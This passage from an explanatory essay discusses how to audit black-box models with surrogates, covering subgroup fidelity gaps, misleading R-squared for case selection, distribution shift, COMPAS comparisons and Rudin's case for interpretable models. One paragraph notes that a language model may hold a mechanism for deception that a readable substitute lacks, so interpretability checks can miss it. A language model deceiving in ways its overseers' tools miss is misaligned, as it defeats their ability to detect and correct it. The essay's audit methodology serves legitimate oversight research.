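The simplest remedy is to score the surrogate separately for each group that matters. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* for models of income, bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending, measuring how often the surrogate and the model made the same yes-or-no prediction. For a neural network that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam, an additive surrogate matched the network's predictions 13.5 percentage points less often for the racial group with the lowest agreement than on average. This was the largest gap for any surrogate fitted to a whole dataset, and no such gap exceeded 1.5 points outside the law-school data.

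An auditor checking for discrimination might use a surrogate to estimate how much higher a model's average prediction is for men than for women. Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that this estimate is wrong by exactly the difference between the surrogate's average errors for men and for women. An auditor can remove this error by fitting the surrogate by least squares with a term for sex, because the surrogate's errors then average zero within each group of the fitting sample. The surrogate can still be wrong about individual men and women.

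In the 2022 audits, the group with the worst surrogates was sometimes not a minority. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, describes a different account, in which explanations are worse for minorities because the training data contain too few of them. But fitting decision-tree surrogates to equal numbers from every group didn't help on most of the audited datasets, and in one case it substantially widened the gap between groups.

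An auditor should also look at the largest errors, especially if someone will use the surrogate to select cases. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, study surrogates that choose promising candidates for expensive experiments. They prove that a surrogate's $R^2$ can be arbitrarily close to 100% while its top choice is the worst candidate. For example, suppose 10,000 patients have risk scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the surrogate copies every score except the lowest, which it moves to the top. Its $R^2$ is 99.9%, but a hospital that used it to find the patient at highest risk would pick the one at lowest risk.

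Ma and Zhao recommend checking the cases the surrogate selects rather than a random sample. In their experiments, such a check tracked the quality of the selections much more reliably than $R^2$ did. An auditor who can query the full model can also list the cases with the largest gaps and see what they have in common.

A program can search for such patterns. *Multiaccuracy* (2018) describes an audit in which a learning algorithm tries to predict a classifier's errors from the classifier's inputs. For a surrogate, the algorithm would predict the gaps between the surrogate's output and the full model's. Among 10,000 stroke patients, about ten would have the clotting disorder, and their average gap would be three standard deviations. If the surrogate is typically off by 0.2 standard deviations for everyone else, ten ordinary patients would have an average gap of only about 0.06. Comparing the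 average gap for patients with a "yes" and patients with a "no" on each yes-or-no input would therefore easily reveal the disorder. A residual tree might miss it because tree-growing software often sets a minimum group size. With a minimum of 50, the tree could not put those ten patients in their own group.

The auditor can also make the rare input common. If half the records in a widened sample have the disorder, the disorder accounts for 69% of the variance, and the surrogate that omits it scores 31%. The auditor should report this score alongside the one for realistic patients rather than replace it, because no hospital has such a population.

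Widening a sample with random noise is less safe. When Burger added normally distributed noise to five numerical inputs from US census records, about 73% of the new records were impossible, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Both figures are zero for most people, so the noise makes each one negative half the time and at least one negative about three-quarters of the time. Keeping the correlations between inputs didn't help. Resampling similar real records produced no impossible values, but it can't add values missing from the data.

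### When the cases change

A surrogate can become inaccurate even if neither model changes. The stand-in surrogate $0.95x_2$ scored 90% earlier on a model that used only $x_1$. If the correlation between the two inputs falls from 0.95 to 0.7 in next year's patients, the surrogate scores 43%.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested a linear surrogate on shifted data from a standard California housing dataset. The full model was a network with one hidden layer of 128 units, trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's summary $R^2$ is called the *linearity score*. The table also shows each model's typical error in predicting house values, in the dataset's units.

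| Incomes | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

In the low-income tail, the surrogate's score fell by more than half. Eshbaugh takes this as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there. But the score could also have fallen because the network's predictions vary less among poor areas.

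The high-income tail is more worrying, because monitoring fidelity alone would not have revealed that the network had become unreliable there. The score hardly changed, although the network's error rose by almost 80% and the surrogate predicted house values better than the network did.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found a similar problem in small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They trained the transformers to match brackets, then simplified one layer's internal calculations and compared each simplified model with the original. On bracket patterns like those in training, a version reduced to four dimensions made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Another simplification did slightly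 better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. Someone who studied only the simplified models would therefore have underestimated the original on new patterns and overestimated it on deeper nesting.

These simplifications change the inside of a model instead of fitting a new one to its outputs, but the same lesson applies to surrogates. A surrogate that matches a model on familiar cases may differ from it in either direction on new ones.

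Fidelity is easy to remeasure because it requires no outcomes. A hospital could run both models on its latest 1,000 patients each month and recompute the score and the typical gap without waiting six months to learn who died. Ma and Zhao treat every audit as valid for only one trained model and one population of cases, so it no longer applies once the developer retrains the model or the cases drift. An audit report should therefore state the model's version, the dates of the records and the range of each input.

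### Faithful to the model, wrong about the world

In a second experiment, Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs and compared three models:

| Model | $R^2$ on actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to the costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate reproduced 92% of the variance in the network's predictions, yet it predicted actual costs worse than a linear model built without using the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage over linear models comes from the behaviour that the surrogate misses.

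That explains why the surrogate does worse than the network, but not why it does worse than the other linear model. To see what could cause this, let $y$ be the actual costs, $f$ the network's predictions and $e = y - f$ its errors. With both linear models fitted by least squares to the same cases, the weights for the actual costs are

$$\beta_y = (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y = \beta_f + (X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top e,$$

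where $\beta_f$ holds the surrogate's weights. The last term is what a linear regression would find if it tried to predict the network's errors from the inputs. If the errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every input, that term is zero and the two linear models are identical. A difference between them is therefore evidence of a systematic error in the network, which a linear correction could reduce.

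If $h$ is the best linear prediction of the network's errors, the surrogate's $R^2$ on the outcome is lower than the other linear model's by $\mathrm{E}(h^2)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$. In the insurance data the gap is $0.78 - 0.67 = 0.11$. The network leaves only 0.13 of the variance unexplained, so for $h$ to account for the whole gap, nearly all of the network's error would have to be linear in the inputs. A linear correction would then raise its $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.98. Such a large and simple mistake would be surprising in a trained network. Some of the gap may instead come from how the surrogate was fitted, or from fitting and scoring on different cases.

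Even without any such mistake, the surrogate could have had high fidelity and still been less accurate than the network. Suppose the network's errors were uncorrelated with the inputs and with its own predictions. The surrogate would then be the same as the linear model, with an $R^2$ of 0.78 on actual costs. Its fidelity would be $0.78/0.87$, or 90%, and the network's entire advantage in accuracy would lie in the other 10%.

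An auditor who has outcomes can turn this algebra into a test by comparing the surrogate with the same kind of model fitted to the outcomes. When Tan and colleagues compared two such models for COMPAS, the number of prior offences had much the same effect in both. But the model fitted to COMPAS scores gave higher risks for Black defendants and for women, and lower risks for white defendants and for men, than the model fitted to actual reoffending.

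These differences suggest what to investigate but do not prove a fault in COMPAS. The data lack some inputs that COMPAS probably uses, and Tan and colleagues note that past discrimination may have biased the recorded outcomes. The two models also differed for people over 70, who made up only 0.5% of the sample.

### The same outputs from different workings

Even a perfect score doesn't show how the full model computes its answers. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) gives a very small example. Two networks each have one input $x$ and two hidden units, which output zero when their weighted input is negative. In both networks, the weights into the hidden units are 1 and 2. The weights from those units to the output are 1 and 1 in network A, and 1.5 and 0.75 in network B. For positive $x$,

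$$A(x) = x + 2x = 3x, \qquad B(x) = 1.5x + 1.5x = 3x,$$

and for negative $x$ both return zero. Each network is a perfect surrogate for the other on any audit sample, and no query could tell them apart. But their hidden units do different shares of the work. Deleting the first unit lowers A's positive outputs by a third and B's by half.

Larger networks can differ much more internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, and that both draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from standard training. The evolved network organised the parts of the picture in a fairly modular way, while the trained network split them into tangled fragments. When the researchers varied single weights, the evolved network's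 picture changed in much more meaningful ways. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) shows that even in networks with only linear units, the weights can change continuously without affecting the output, although some versions are more sensitive to noise than others.

These differences matter to someone who plans to edit or retrain a network, but much less to a regulator who asks whether a lender's decisions depend on age. Reliance, as defined at the start, is a property of the outputs, so two models with identical outputs for every possible input rely on the same inputs. An audit can still go wrong, because two models may match on the sample and differ elsewhere.

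Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the "proxy fidelity problem" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Researchers often study a language model through a more readable substitute for its internal computations. Even if they find no mechanism for deception in the substitute, the original may have one, because the two can reach the same outputs through different computations. The survey suggests making matching changes inside both models and checking whether the effects agree, but this requires access to the original model's internal activity, which outsiders often lack.

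Even inspecting a model's internals doesn't always identify a single explanation of how it works. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation of how the networks computed simple logical functions. Several different explanations passed the usual tests for the same network. An auditor can say that a five-input formula reproduces 95% of the variance in a model's outputs, but shouldn't say that the model "works by" adding up those five inputs.

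### Why explain a black box at all?

Rudin argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She writes that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If a surrogate gets the model's prediction wrong in 10% of cases, someone who can't tell which cases those are can't trust either model. People also have to troubleshoot two models instead of one when something goes wrong.

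Her argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. She says that when the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, simple and complex models usually predict about equally well. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, yet in data from Broward County, Florida, it predicted arrests no better than three rules. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The longer questionnaire also creates more chances for clerical mistakes. If staff have an independent 1% chance of entering each of 130 items wrongly, about 73% of questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

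Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

This argument is strong for a hospital about to buy a model, but less useful to an auditor, who often has no say in the choice. Courts and lenders were already using the proprietary scores that Tan and colleagues audited, and refusing to summarise such a model wouldn't make it readable. An auditor who can query the model can also partly answer the objection about the wrong 10% by comparing the model's outputs with the surrogate's to find which cases the surrogate gets wrong.

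Rudin also proposes calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The term suits projection well because it describes what the method produces without implying anything about how the model works.

An audit can even support Rudin's case. If a readable model predicts outcomes as well as the full model, the hospital has a good reason to switch. But the surrogate may be the wrong replacement. In the insurance experiment, a linear model fitted directly to the costs predicted them better than the surrogate did. That linear model was still nine percentage points behind the network, so Rudin's rule would have excluded the network only if a readable model with curves and interactions could have matched it.
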